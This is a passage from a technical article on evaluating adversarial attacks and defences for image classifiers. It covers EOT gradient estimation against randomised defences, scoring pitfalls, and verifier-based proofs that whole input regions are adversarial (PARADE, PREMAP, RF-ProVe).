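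*AngleRoCL* (2025) covers angles more systematically, from −70 to 70 degrees in steps of 10, so the tester can't favour easy angles. Its patches had average success rates of 61.87%, 55.33% and 69.07% in three environments, while an older type of patch failed completely.

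## Can EOT mislead tests of randomised defences?

Testers also use EOT on randomised defences, which are classifiers that add fresh randomness each time they classify an image. For example, a defence might rotate the image by a random angle before the network processes it. The same image can therefore receive different labels on different tries. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. To measure it, a tester has to find alterations that fool the classifier on most of its random draws. Testers usually do this by averaging the attack's gradient over K draws at each step of the search.

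A poor EOT gradient weakens the attack on a randomised defence, so fewer images fool the classifier and the tester reports a robust accuracy that is too high. This differs from the error caused by a misleading EOT score, which overstates the robustness of an adversarial example.

### Why too few draws make a defence look strong

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to randomised defences. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, in some cases through randomness. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For the random defences they used the identity

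∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

where t is the random transformation and f is the classifier. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so the mean over K draws is correct on average.

Any single estimate can still be far off. The gradient from one draw consists of the true average gradient, μ, plus noise specific to that draw. Averaging K independent draws leaves μ unchanged and divides the mean squared length of the noise by K. In thousands of dimensions the noise is usually almost at right angles to μ, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and μ is about

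1 / √(1 + ρ/K)

where ρ is the mean squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of μ. For a small step of fixed L2 length, this cosine is also the share of the possible increase in expected loss that the attack achieves.

The table shows the effect when the noise in one draw is five times as long as μ, so ρ is 25. Attacks with an L∞ limit usually move every pixel by the same amount and use only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. The last column therefore gives the share of pixels that move in the right direction, if the noise at each pixel follows a bell curve and is five times as large as the mean.

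| Draws per step (K) | Share of the possible gain, L2 step | Pixels moved the right way, L∞ step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 58% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% |
| 100 | 89% | 98% |

If the search ends before the image crosses the decision boundary, the tester counts that image as robust. Extra steps can partly replace extra draws because each step uses fresh randomness, so over many steps the useful movement adds up while much of the noise cancels out.

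### How many draws are enough?

Guesmi and Shafique tested the effect of K on their own defence in *DRIFT* (September 2025), which is unrelated to the robot-model attack of the same name. The defence passes each image through one of four small trained filters, chosen at random, before a standard classifier labels it. Training pushes the filters' gradients apart, so an alteration optimised for one filter tends to fail on the others. The table gives the robust accuracy of a protected ImageNet classifier, ViT-B/16, as K varies and all other attack settings stay fixed.

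| L∞ limit | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | Drop from 5 to 10 | Drop from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 4.76 | 1.06 |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 10.05 | 3.71 |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 13.23 | 5.82 |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 12.70 | 6.34 |

Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at the smallest limit, 1/255, and by about 19 points at the two largest. Robust accuracy had nearly levelled off at 1/255 but not at the larger limits. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still removed a quarter of the remaining robust accuracy. If the drops kept shrinking at the same rate with each doubling, robust accuracy would settle at about 76%, 59%, 34% and 12%, from the smallest limit to the largest. Three draw counts are too few for a reliable extrapolation, but 20 draws were clearly not enough at the larger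 limits.

In their main comparison with other defences, Guesmi and Shafique report 56.74% for this classifier at 4/255, which is close to the result for five draws and 18 points above that for 20. In their discussion, they highlight an even higher figure, 64.17%, from an attack that ignores the filters when it computes gradients. Ignoring them helps against defences without usable gradients, but these filters can be differentiated exactly, so here it only weakened the attack.

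If a defence's only source of randomness is a choice among four equally likely filters, averaging one gradient through each filter gives the exact expected gradient, so sampling is unnecessary. Five random draws would include all four filters only 23% of the time.

The number of draws needed differs greatly between defences, so a value of K that suits one can be far too low for another. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain above 10 draws. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested a defence that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. In a trial on 32 images, the attack needed many draws to work well, with no consistent gain beyond 100.

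### Many random defences fall without EOT

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, questioned whether these tests need EOT. They attacked five defences that other researchers had already broken with EOT, this time using one draw per step and adjusting the number and size of the steps. The table compares the attacks by gradients computed per image and success rate.

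| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of activations | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection test | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

These defences were too weakly randomised to stop an ordinary attack. Gao and colleagues explain that such an attack's many small steps already average over the randomness. They found the same for a defence that rotates each image by up to 90 degrees either way, where untargeted attacks with 50 gradients per image always succeeded, whether they used one random draw per step or five.

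EOT did help against stronger randomness. For a defence that adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, targeted attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one. Both attacks computed 1,000 gradients, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. In the *DRIFT* test, the number of steps stayed fixed, so the attack with 20 draws per step computed four times as many gradients as the one with five. Some of the drop in robust accuracy may therefore come from the extra computation. Running the five-draw attack for four times as many steps would show how much.

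When EOT does not strengthen an attack, testers often take this as a sign that the ordinary gradients are reliable. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) draws this conclusion about its own defence after finding an EOT attack no stronger than a standard one. The randomness may be weak, as in most of the cases Gao and colleagues studied, but the same result would also occur if something other than randomness were making the gradients unreliable.

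Zhang and colleagues found such a case in a defence that used an unusual rule to combine its internal predictions. They optimised the attack against a version that took a simple mean, then applied the altered images to the real defence. This cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered it only to 27.5%, and further adjustments, including more steps and more draws, reduced it to 11.3%. Under AutoAttack, which the defence's creators had used, it was 61.8%.

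Gao and colleagues found that randomness strong enough to hinder an attack also makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so developers retrain the classifier on transformed images. In tests of BaRT, which applies a random sequence of image transformations, this retraining restored accuracy to more than 90% but raised attack success to nearly 100%. Much of the earlier protection had come from the classifier's unstable response to the transformations.

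### Is EOT aimed at the wrong classifier?

Even a perfect EOT gradient may mislead if the defence behaves very differently from one random draw to the next. Liu and Wei make this argument about diffusion-based purification in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, first released in May 2025. This defence adds random noise to an image, uses a generative model to remove it, and classifies the result. Once the random draw is fixed, the process is a deterministic classifier. EOT optimises an alteration against the average of many such classifiers, and the test then applies that alteration to a single new one. Liu and Wei therefore call EOT a transfer attack, meaning an attack built on one classifier and used on another.

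In their measurements, changing the random draw caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as changing the input within the attacker's limit. Attacks optimised for two different fixed draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and an EOT attack had a correlation of 0.17 with an attack on a fixed draw. The table compares robust accuracy under different attacks.

| Attack and scoring | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
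|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Optimised for one fixed draw, scored on another | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| Standard attack, scored on fresh draws | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| EOT attack, scored on fresh draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Optimised for and scored on the same draw | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Liu and Wei treat the last row as the defence's true robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attacker needs. The description of EOT as a transfer attack is fair, but the conclusion about robustness goes too far. In the usual threat model, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define it, the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the draw the defence will use. An attacker who knows the draw has information that a real defence may never reveal.

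Suppose a defence has two equally likely states, and every image has one alteration that fools the first state and another that fools the second, but none that fools both. An attacker who knows the state always succeeds, while one who has to guess it succeeds half the time. Robust accuracy against the guessing attacker is therefore 50%, and more precise gradients would not lower it.

The low correlations don't show that EOT is far from the best possible attack on an unknown draw. In a simple model, the best attack direction for each draw is the sum of a shared component and an unrelated component specific to that draw. If the best directions for two draws have a correlation of 0.08, the shared direction itself has a correlation of only √0.08, or about 0.28, with the best direction for any one draw. The measured 0.17 leaves room for improvement, but the target is closer to 0.28 than to 1.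 This is only a rough guide, because real attacks take many steps and limit the change to each pixel.

Running EOT with more draws would show how much of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% comes from a noisy gradient and how much from the attacker not knowing the draw. Liu and Wei did not test this, though they expect many more draws to lower the measured robustness. They also cite two earlier EOT evaluations in which diffusion defences had robust accuracies of about 46% on CIFAR-10. The settings differ, but these results suggest that 59.3% is too high.

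A random draw that the attacker doesn't know also gives less protection if they can try again. If an altered image fools the defence in 10% of draws, submitting it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one success. Robust accuracy measured on a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to the security of a system that accepts unlimited uploads.

The mismatch largely disappears if the defence averages over many draws before choosing a label, because the attack and the defence then use the same average, apart from sampling error. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu defined their defence this way in *Stochastic Security* (2020). It purifies images with a long random process guided by an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible an image is. Whether the transfer argument applies to a test therefore depends on how the tester scores the altered images.

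### Scoring on one draw can also mislead

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, studied both the gradients and the scoring. Purification can take more than a thousand steps, and storing them all to compute an exact gradient takes so much memory that earlier testers used approximations. Du and colleagues instead recompute the steps as needed, which roughly doubles the running time.

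With 20 draws per step on CIFAR-10, a smoothed version of the energy-based defence had a robust accuracy of 49.80% when the attack used approximate gradients, but only 6.08% when it used exact gradients. Averaging over draws reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove errors that all the draws share.

Du and colleagues also separated the attack from the scoring. They saved the final altered images, purified each one again with 50 fresh draws, and classified it by the average output. They did this for their own attack and for DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion defences. The table gives the robust accuracies for two diffusion defences on CIFAR-10.

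| Defence | Attack | Originally reported | One fresh draw | 50 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | DiffAttack | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Discrete diffusion | DiffAttack | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| Continuous diffusion | Exact gradients | | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion | Exact gradients | | 40.20% | 35.29% |

With 50 draws, robust accuracy against DiffAttack was 13 to 15 points higher than its creators had reported. Their figures therefore made the attack look too strong and the defence too weak, which is the opposite of the error caused by a small K.

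Du and colleagues warn that a test can overstate an attack's success if the program records success at the first wrong label during the search. Suppose an image receives a wrong label in 2% of draws, and the program checks one fresh draw at each of 100 steps. It has an 87% chance of finding at least one wrong label, even if the search has not changed the image at all. Scoring the same image on a new draw would give the correct label 98% of the time. Du and colleagues found that images saved at the first wrong label had a much lower loss than those saved later in the search, so their wrong labels were less stable.

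Different image sets may explain part of the gap. Du and colleagues used 510 images, while the original DiffAttack percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 images. The typical sampling error would then be about 6 points. The comparison between one draw and 50 avoids this problem because it uses the same 510 images, and it still shows rises of 6 and 3 points.

Even without this kind of selection, scoring each image on one draw estimates the average chance of a correct label, while averaging over 50 draws estimates the share of images that usually receive the correct label. An image that receives the correct label in 70% of draws will pass a majority vote over 50 draws more than 99% of the time, and one that receives it in 30% of draws will almost always fail.

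Scoring over many draws therefore tends to raise a high robust accuracy and lower a low one. In the exact-gradient tests on the 510 CIFAR-10 images, every robust accuracy above 50% rose when Du and colleagues scored over 50 draws instead of one, and every one below 50% fell. Both measures are valid, but a tester should use the one that matches how the defence will work in practice.

A single draw also gives less repeatable results. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% when scored with one draw, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% when scored with 50.

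### What a report should state

Reports of these tests should state K, how many search steps were run and whether the gradients were exact. They should also give the total number of gradients computed per image, because more steps can partly replace more draws. For the scoring, they should state how many fresh draws each saved image received and whether the result is an average over single draws or the outcome of a vote.

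Scoring saved images in a separate program also catches mistakes in the attack. The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that allowed changes of ten times the limit. For the corrected version, they saved one attack's altered images and checked them with a second program that did nothing else. They ran every test ten times and reported results with their standard deviations, such as 11.3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard deviation leaves out the uncertainty from testing only 100 images, which adds a typical error of about 3 points.

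Repeated scoring takes much less time than the search. For the energy-based defence, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to re-score saved examples and 13 minutes to run the standard evaluation, so running time is a poor reason to rely on one draw.

The report should also include a convergence curve, which plots robust accuracy against K at each perturbation limit. A tester can keep doubling K until the drop in accuracy is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Each limit needs its own curve, since in *DRIFT* a test at 1/255 alone would have suggested that 20 draws were enough. A second curve, with K fixed and the number of steps increasing, helps separate the effect of more draws from that of more computation.

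An attack may still have failed even when the curve is flat. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier built from coupled oscillators with random starting states. They reported a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for random classifiers, with 20 draws per step. In a separate attack with K fixed at 5, they increased the number of steps from 10 to 100, and robust accuracy fell from 79.80% to 76.10%, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. They did not report a similar test for K.

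Images altered to fool a different network, an ordinary ResNet-50, then reduced the classifier's accuracy to 70.59%. An attack that makes no use of the defence should be weaker than one with full access to it, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list the opposite result as a warning sign of misleading gradients. Habibi and colleagues therefore say that their main result, 76.63%, is not a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under the transfer attack was 6.04 points below that figure, a larger gap than the 5.34-point lead they claimed over the best earlier random defence.

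## Can a whole region be proved adversarial?

A verifier covers every input in a box, so if its bounds are tight enough, it can rule out small pockets where the attack fails, which a finite sample could miss. Dimitrov and colleagues developed PARADE (short for "provably robust adversarial examples") to find large boxes that a verifier can prove are adversarial throughout.

### How PARADE finds a provable box

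For changes to pixels, PARADE works as follows:

1. Ordinary attacks produce thousands of adversarial images near one test image, all with the same wrong label. PARADE fits a hyperbox around them, which may also contain correctly labelled images.
2. For each rival label, the verifier computes a linear function that never exceeds the target label's lead over that rival anywhere in the box. PARADE uses the function with the lowest minimum, L(x) = a·x + b.
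3. If this minimum, e, is zero or more, PARADE returns the box.
4. If e is negative, PARADE shrinks the box until the minimum of the same function is at least −p. Here p is c times the size of e, and c is a setting between 0 and 1. Once p falls below a small threshold, PARADE sets it to zero.
5. PARADE returns to step 2 with the smaller box, for which the verifier computes a new and usually tighter function.

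A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the box. Each pixel with a positive weight sits at its lower limit there, and each pixel with a negative weight at its upper limit. PARADE can therefore choose the new limits l and u in step 4 by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently:

maximise Σⱼ (uⱼ − lⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ [max(0, aⱼ)·lⱼ + min(0, aⱼ)·uⱼ] + b ≥ −p

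The new limits must also lie within the old ones. Narrowing pixel j's range by one unit raises the minimum by |aⱼ|. The program therefore narrows the ranges of the pixels with the largest weights first, and may fix some of these pixels at a single value while leaving other pixels' ranges unchanged.

Suppose there are only two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and L(x) = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2. The minimum of L is −2, where both pixels are 0. With p = 0, the linear program raises the lower limit of x₁ to 0.5 and keeps half of the square. Uniform shrinking, which Dimitrov and colleagues used as a baseline, moves every limit inwards by the same amount, which would have to be 0.4 here, leaving 4% of the square.

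The setting c controls how much PARADE removes in each round. If c is 0, the next box is certain to pass, but it may be much smaller than necessary because the verifier computed L for the larger box, where its bounds were looser. With c = 0.65, p is 1.3 in the example, and the lower limit of x₁ rises only to 0.175. The verifier then checks the new box, which still covers 82.5% of the square.

When Dimitrov and colleagues raised c from 0.45 to 0.85 in a test on 46 regions of scaled and shifted MNIST digits, the number of regions with a proof rose from 25 to 44, and the average time rose from 264 to 871 seconds. They used 0.65 for most geometric tests, a value that gave 42 proofs in this one. Some of PARADE's failures therefore come from the choice of c, and a slower run with a higher c might have succeeded.

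If the verifier's function never gets looser when the box shrinks, the shortfall after i rounds is at most cⁱ times the original. For c = 0.65, that is 1.3% after ten rounds, and the threshold in step 4 then ends the search. Common verifiers occasionally break this condition, so PARADE also limits the number of rounds.

PARADE is sound because it returns a box only in step 3, after the verifier has shown that the target label scores highest at every point inside it. A poor set of attacks or a bad value of c can shrink the box or make the search fail, but cannot produce a false proof.

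This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the certified radius given by a theorem from the one a program computes, which may be unsound. For a linear classifier, the theoretical radius is the size of the total divided by the length of the weight vector. For the altered image in the cat-and-dog example, it is 0.284/0.28, or about 1.01. If rounding made the computed radius slightly larger, an image between the two radii could still be labelled "cat". A tester could reduce this risk by requiring a small positive lead in step 3 instead of accepting zero.

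### Proofs for pixel changes and transformations

Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those the network already mislabelled. Each region in the table is for one image and one wrong label that an attack could make the network give it. A method succeeded if its box contained more than 1,000 adversarial images.

| Network | Neurons | Regions | Successes, uniform shrinking | Successes, PARADE | Median images per box, uniform | Median images per box, PARADE |
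|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 53 | 41 | 53 | 10^24 | 10^121 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 10^339 | 10^494 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 10^9 | 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 44 | 28 | 44 | 10^360 | 10^486 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 36 | 26 | 36 | 10^380 | 10^573 |

PARADE succeeded on 193 of the 194 regions and uniform shrinking on 141. On the largest network, PARADE took about two minutes per region. Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted a stronger competitor, a 2019 method by Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, to another fully connected MNIST network. Running times were similar, but PARADE succeeded on all 84 regions, with a median size of 10^184 images, while the older method succeeded on 76, with a median size of 10^46.

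Rotation, scaling and shearing require an extra step, because a pixel's brightness does not change linearly with the angle. A tool called DeepG builds a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, that contains every image a range of transformation parameters can produce. A verifier then checks the polyhedron. PARADE shrinks the parameter ranges instead of the pixel ranges.

The objective also changes from the sum of the widths to the logarithm of the volume. Fixing a few pixels out of thousands matters little, but fixing one parameter out of three would flatten the box into a sheet. The logarithm prevents this because it falls without limit as any width approaches zero. The problem is no longer linear, so PARADE searches with gradients from 50 starting points on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10, and keeps the best result.

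The baseline divided the starting box into more pieces and verified each piece without shrinking it. On the large MNIST network, with rotation, scaling and shearing, PARADE succeeded on 44 of 50 regions in an average of 835 seconds, while the baseline succeeded on 9 in an average of 812 seconds. Across all nine combinations of network and transformations, PARADE succeeded on 356 of 392 regions and the baseline on 33.

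In these tests, PARADE also split the starting box, usually in two, and shrank each part separately. A proved "region" can therefore be two boxes with an unproved gap between them.

### What a count of 10^573 images means

The number of images in a hyperbox is the product of the number of levels each colour value can take. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so in a hyperbox of about 10^573 images, each value could take only about 1.54 levels if every value had the same number.

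A box of 10^573 images cannot vary every colour value equally, because each value takes a whole number of levels. Allowing two levels for 1,903 of the 3,072 colour values already gives 10^573 images, so at least 1,169 values must be fixed at a single level. The attack in this test could change each value by at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two levels out of 255 in either direction. That allows up to five levels per colour value and about 10^2147 images in total, of which the box contains a tiny fraction.

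Counts from different datasets are also hard to compare. The small MNIST network's median of 10^494 is lower than 10^573, but MNIST images have only 784 pixels, so its median works out to an average of 4.3 levels per pixel. The MNIST box is wider in each dimension, partly because the attack's limit on MNIST was 15 times as large.

For geometric transformations, the counts refer to the polyhedron of images that DeepG builds, and most of these images are not transformed versions of the original. Three 64-bit numbers can specify at most about 10^58 transformations, while Dimitrov and colleagues report more than 10^599 images for one CIFAR-10 test. The proof covers all of these images, but a defender would learn more about how far an attacker can turn or stretch the picture from the widths of the angle, scale and shear ranges than from the count.

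### A test against smoothed classifiers

Dimitrov and colleagues also tested whether the centre of a proved box is a stronger attack than the adversarial images PARADE built the box around. They trained networks with the same five architectures on images with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.15), then turned them into smoothed classifiers, which take a vote over noisy copies of an image. They ran PARADE on the original network and applied the centre of the resulting box to the smoothed one. They measured an attack's strength by the certified radius around it, within which the smoothed classifier keeps giving the wrong label.

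This radius was two to six times as large for PARADE's centres as for the average individual attack, depending on the network. It was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large as for individual attacks at the 95th percentile of strength, and 1.7 to 3.8 times as large as for the centres of boxes from uniform shrinking.

The conditions favoured PARADE in some ways. For each image, Dimitrov and colleagues set the distance limit at the point where at least 10% of 500 attacks fooled the original network. They left out images whose limit was more than a third larger than the smoothed classifier's certified radius around the unaltered image. They also tested every method at the noise strength that gave PARADE the largest radius, because tuning it for each attack would have taken too long.

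None of the competing attacks targeted the smoothed classifier directly, although Salman and colleagues had done so in 2019. The test also did not include the centres of unproved boxes that have high EOT scores. A noisy copy almost never stays inside the proved box, because every pixel would have to stay within its limits. The advantage may therefore come from choosing a point deep inside an adversarial region, and the centre of an unproved box might work equally well.

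### Where the proofs stop

The largest network in these tests had 62,464 neurons. Dimitrov and colleagues describe it as among the largest that verifiers could then handle quickly and precisely, and they name scaling to ImageNet as the main obstacle to practical use. The large CIFAR-10 network and the networks in the geometric tests had also been specially trained to be robust, so the success rates may not hold for ordinary networks of the same size.

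Loose bounds are the main reason for the limit. Most neurons in these networks apply a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input is bounded only between −1 and 1, either case could apply, so the verifier encloses the function's bent graph between straight lines. The upper line rises from an output of 0 at input −1 to an output of 1 at input 1, so it allows an output of 0.5 at input 0, where the true output is 0.

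These errors add up over thousands of undecided neurons. On two of the MNIST networks, the verifier's first lower bound on the target label's lead was below −1,000, and PARADE could not converge from there. Dimitrov and colleagues had to shrink those boxes uniformly until the bound rose above −100 before running PARADE. Some of the six geometric regions without a proof on the large MNIST network may therefore contain sizeable adversarial boxes.

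A proof also covers only the transformations in its mathematical model. A proof for a box of pixel changes does not cover rotated images, nor does one for a box of rotations cover changes in lighting. If the model is wrong, the proof applies to images that no camera will record. A verifier could have confirmed that Yuan and Zhang's warped patches succeeded in simulated close, oblique views, although the printed patches almost never worked in those views.

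### What a single box leaves out

A single box can also fit the adversarial region poorly. In the cube with one dead corner, the attack fails only where angle, scale and shear are all below 0.3, so 97.3% of the cube is adversarial. A box that avoids the dead corner must keep at least one parameter at 0.3 or above throughout, so the largest such box covers 70% of the cube. A perfect verifier could prove that whole box adversarial, but another 27.3% of the cube is adversarial and lies outside it.

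Three boxes cover everything:

| Angle | Scale | Shear | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 70% |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 21% |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 6.3% |

A small failure in the middle limits what a single box can cover even more. If the attack fails only in a central cube with sides of 0.1, 99.9% of the settings are adversarial, but the largest box that avoids the cube covers 45% of the settings. A low proved share can therefore come from the shape of the region as well as from a weak attack or loose bounds.

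Boxes also fit sloping boundaries badly. In the pyramid example, the boundary cuts diagonally across a corner, and the attack fails where the three parameters add up to less than 0.65. The largest adversarial box covers 48% of the parameter space, and no finite number of boxes can fill the rest of the adversarial region exactly. A polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces at any angle, describes this region with a single extra inequality.

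Dimitrov and colleagues included an optional step that cuts a polytope out of the starting box, always keeping PARADE's proved box inside it. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the polytope contained at most 10^654 images, compared with 10^573 in the proved box. Because the polytope's figure is only an upper limit, the actual gain is unknown. The step works only for pixel changes because it cannot handle the kind of errors DeepG introduces.

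### Building a region from many proved pieces

The preimage of a label is the set of all inputs to which a network gives that label. An under-approximation of the preimage contains only inputs with that label, while an over-approximation contains all such inputs and possibly others. If an under-approximation fills 90% of a region and an over-approximation fills 95%, the network gives the label to between 90% and 95% of the region.

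*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds both kinds of approximation from non-overlapping polytopes. Like PARADE, it starts from linear lower bounds on the chosen label's lead over its rivals. It then keeps the part of the box where all the bounds are at least zero, rather than requiring the whole box to pass. This part is a polytope containing only inputs with that label. In the two-pixel example, this keeps the 62.5% of the square where 4x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, compared with 50% for the best box.

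To cover more of the preimage, PREMAP divides the region and repeats the process in each part. It samples inputs to estimate how much of the label's preimage is still uncovered in each part, then splits the part with the most uncovered. It halves the range of one input when there are few input dimensions, and splits on an undecided ReLU neuron when there are many. On one side of a ReLU split the neuron's output equals its input, and on the other it is zero, so the verifier can drop the loose straight-line bounds for that neuron.

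PREMAP also adjusts the slopes of the remaining lines to make the polytopes as large as possible. A user can stop it at any time and still have a valid under-approximation. It uses samples to guide the search and estimate the volumes, but not to prove that the inputs in a polytope have the label. A reported coverage of 90% is therefore usually an estimate, even though PREMAP has proved that every input in the polytopes has the label.

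Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an exact method on nine small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons. The exact method averaged 6,363 seconds and 131 polytopes. PREMAP covered 90.8% of the preimage in 11 seconds with 15 polytopes.

PREMAP's image tests used an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP covered 75% of the correctly labelled part of the region with 563 polytopes, in about six minutes. In another test, a patch in the centre of the image could take any pattern. PREMAP covered everything with one polytope when the patch was 3 by 3 pixels, but when it was 4 by 4, PREMAP had covered 43% after 678 polytopes and nearly nine minutes.

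Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended the algorithm, as PREMAP2, to convolutional networks, which have many more neurons. Their network for 32-by-32-pixel images has 28,800 in the first layer alone. PREMAP2 splits on the neurons whose straight-line approximations cause the largest errors, whereas the original preferred neurons that divided the samples evenly. It also draws new samples when a part has too few left, and skips slow calculations for parts that seem settled already, judging by the samples.

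Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 and the original version on traffic-sign images with patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, with a time limit of ten minutes and a target coverage of 90%. PREMAP2 reached the target in 70% of cases on the convolutional network and 85% on a fully connected one, compared with 36% and 50% for the original. They also added confidence intervals for the estimated volumes. With 2,000 samples per part, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

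Neither study aimed to prove a region adversarial. In their image tests, both approximated the part of the region that the network labels correctly. Björklund and colleagues also used samples to estimate the proportion of all possible patches that would change the label at different positions on a sign.

The same results do contain some proofs about adversarial inputs. An over-approximation of the correct label's preimage includes every correctly labelled input, so any input in the region but outside the over-approximation must be mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues computed such over-approximations for central patches of 10 by 10 and 11 by 11 pixels. In both cases, the full region was too large to meet their target, so the final approximation must have excluded part of the region. They do not report how large the excluded part was, whether it was connected, or which wrong labels it received.

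A direct test would use the attacker's label instead of the correct one, which changes only the inequalities at the network's output. For transformed images, PREMAP would also need a tool like DeepG to relate the transformation parameters to the pixels. The geometric regions in the PARADE tests had only three or four parameters, few enough for PREMAP to split directly.

### Faster boxes without a full proof

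Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the proof for each piece with a statistical guarantee.

Their method, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs with the network and uses them to build many small decision trees. Each tree divides the region into boxes by splitting the range of one input variable at a time. RF-ProVe collects the boxes in which every sampled input has the desired label and draws more samples from those that have few. It keeps a box only if it has at least 1,379 samples, all with the desired label. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, this gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box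 has that label.

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP on the collision-avoidance networks and on three controllers, which balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and guide an aircraft back into formation. The target coverage was 90% for collision avoidance and formation flying, and 75% for the other two.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | PREMAP: pieces, coverage, time | RF-ProVe: pieces, coverage, time |
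|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 4 | 21 | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 128 | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft landing | 8 | 128 | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Formation flying | 8 | 512 | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe was faster than PREMAP on every task and needed no more pieces. At most 0.3% of the volume of RF-ProVe's boxes had the wrong label, within the allowed 0.5%. Without the additional samples, this share rose to more than 3% on the two tasks with eight inputs.

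Marzari and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the preimage RF-ProVe will cover, but their tests do not meet its conditions. For eight input dimensions and the tree depth they chose, the theorem requires more than 10^15 labelled inputs, and they used 20,000. The coverage figures in the table therefore come from a separate sample of 10,000 inputs.

They left out image datasets because, they argued, boxes of pixel values are hard to interpret and existing methods already struggled with eight inputs. Their largest synthetic test had 30 inputs. None of their tests involved adversarial examples, but the method would suit the transformation-parameter boxes in Dimitrov and colleagues' corner test. It only needs to run the network and read the label, so it would need no bounds on rotated pixels and could work with much larger networks than a verifier can handle. But a box that just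 meets the 99.5% requirement could still contain a non-adversarial cube with sides 17% as long as the box's.

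## Which measures lie between an average and a proof?

Several measures fall between an average, which works for any network but can hide a dead corner, and a proof, which covers every setting in a region but works only for fairly small networks. The table compares them on the cube with one dead corner and on a second region whose failures are scattered evenly. Both regions have an average of 97.3%, and a useful measure should give them different values. Each region is divided into 1,000 cells with sides of 0.1. All the values are exact except the confidence bound, which assumes 27 failures in 1,000 random draws.

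| Measure | Cube with one dead corner | Evenly scattered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 95% lower confidence bound on the average | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Does the attack fail on at most 5% of settings? | Yes | Yes |
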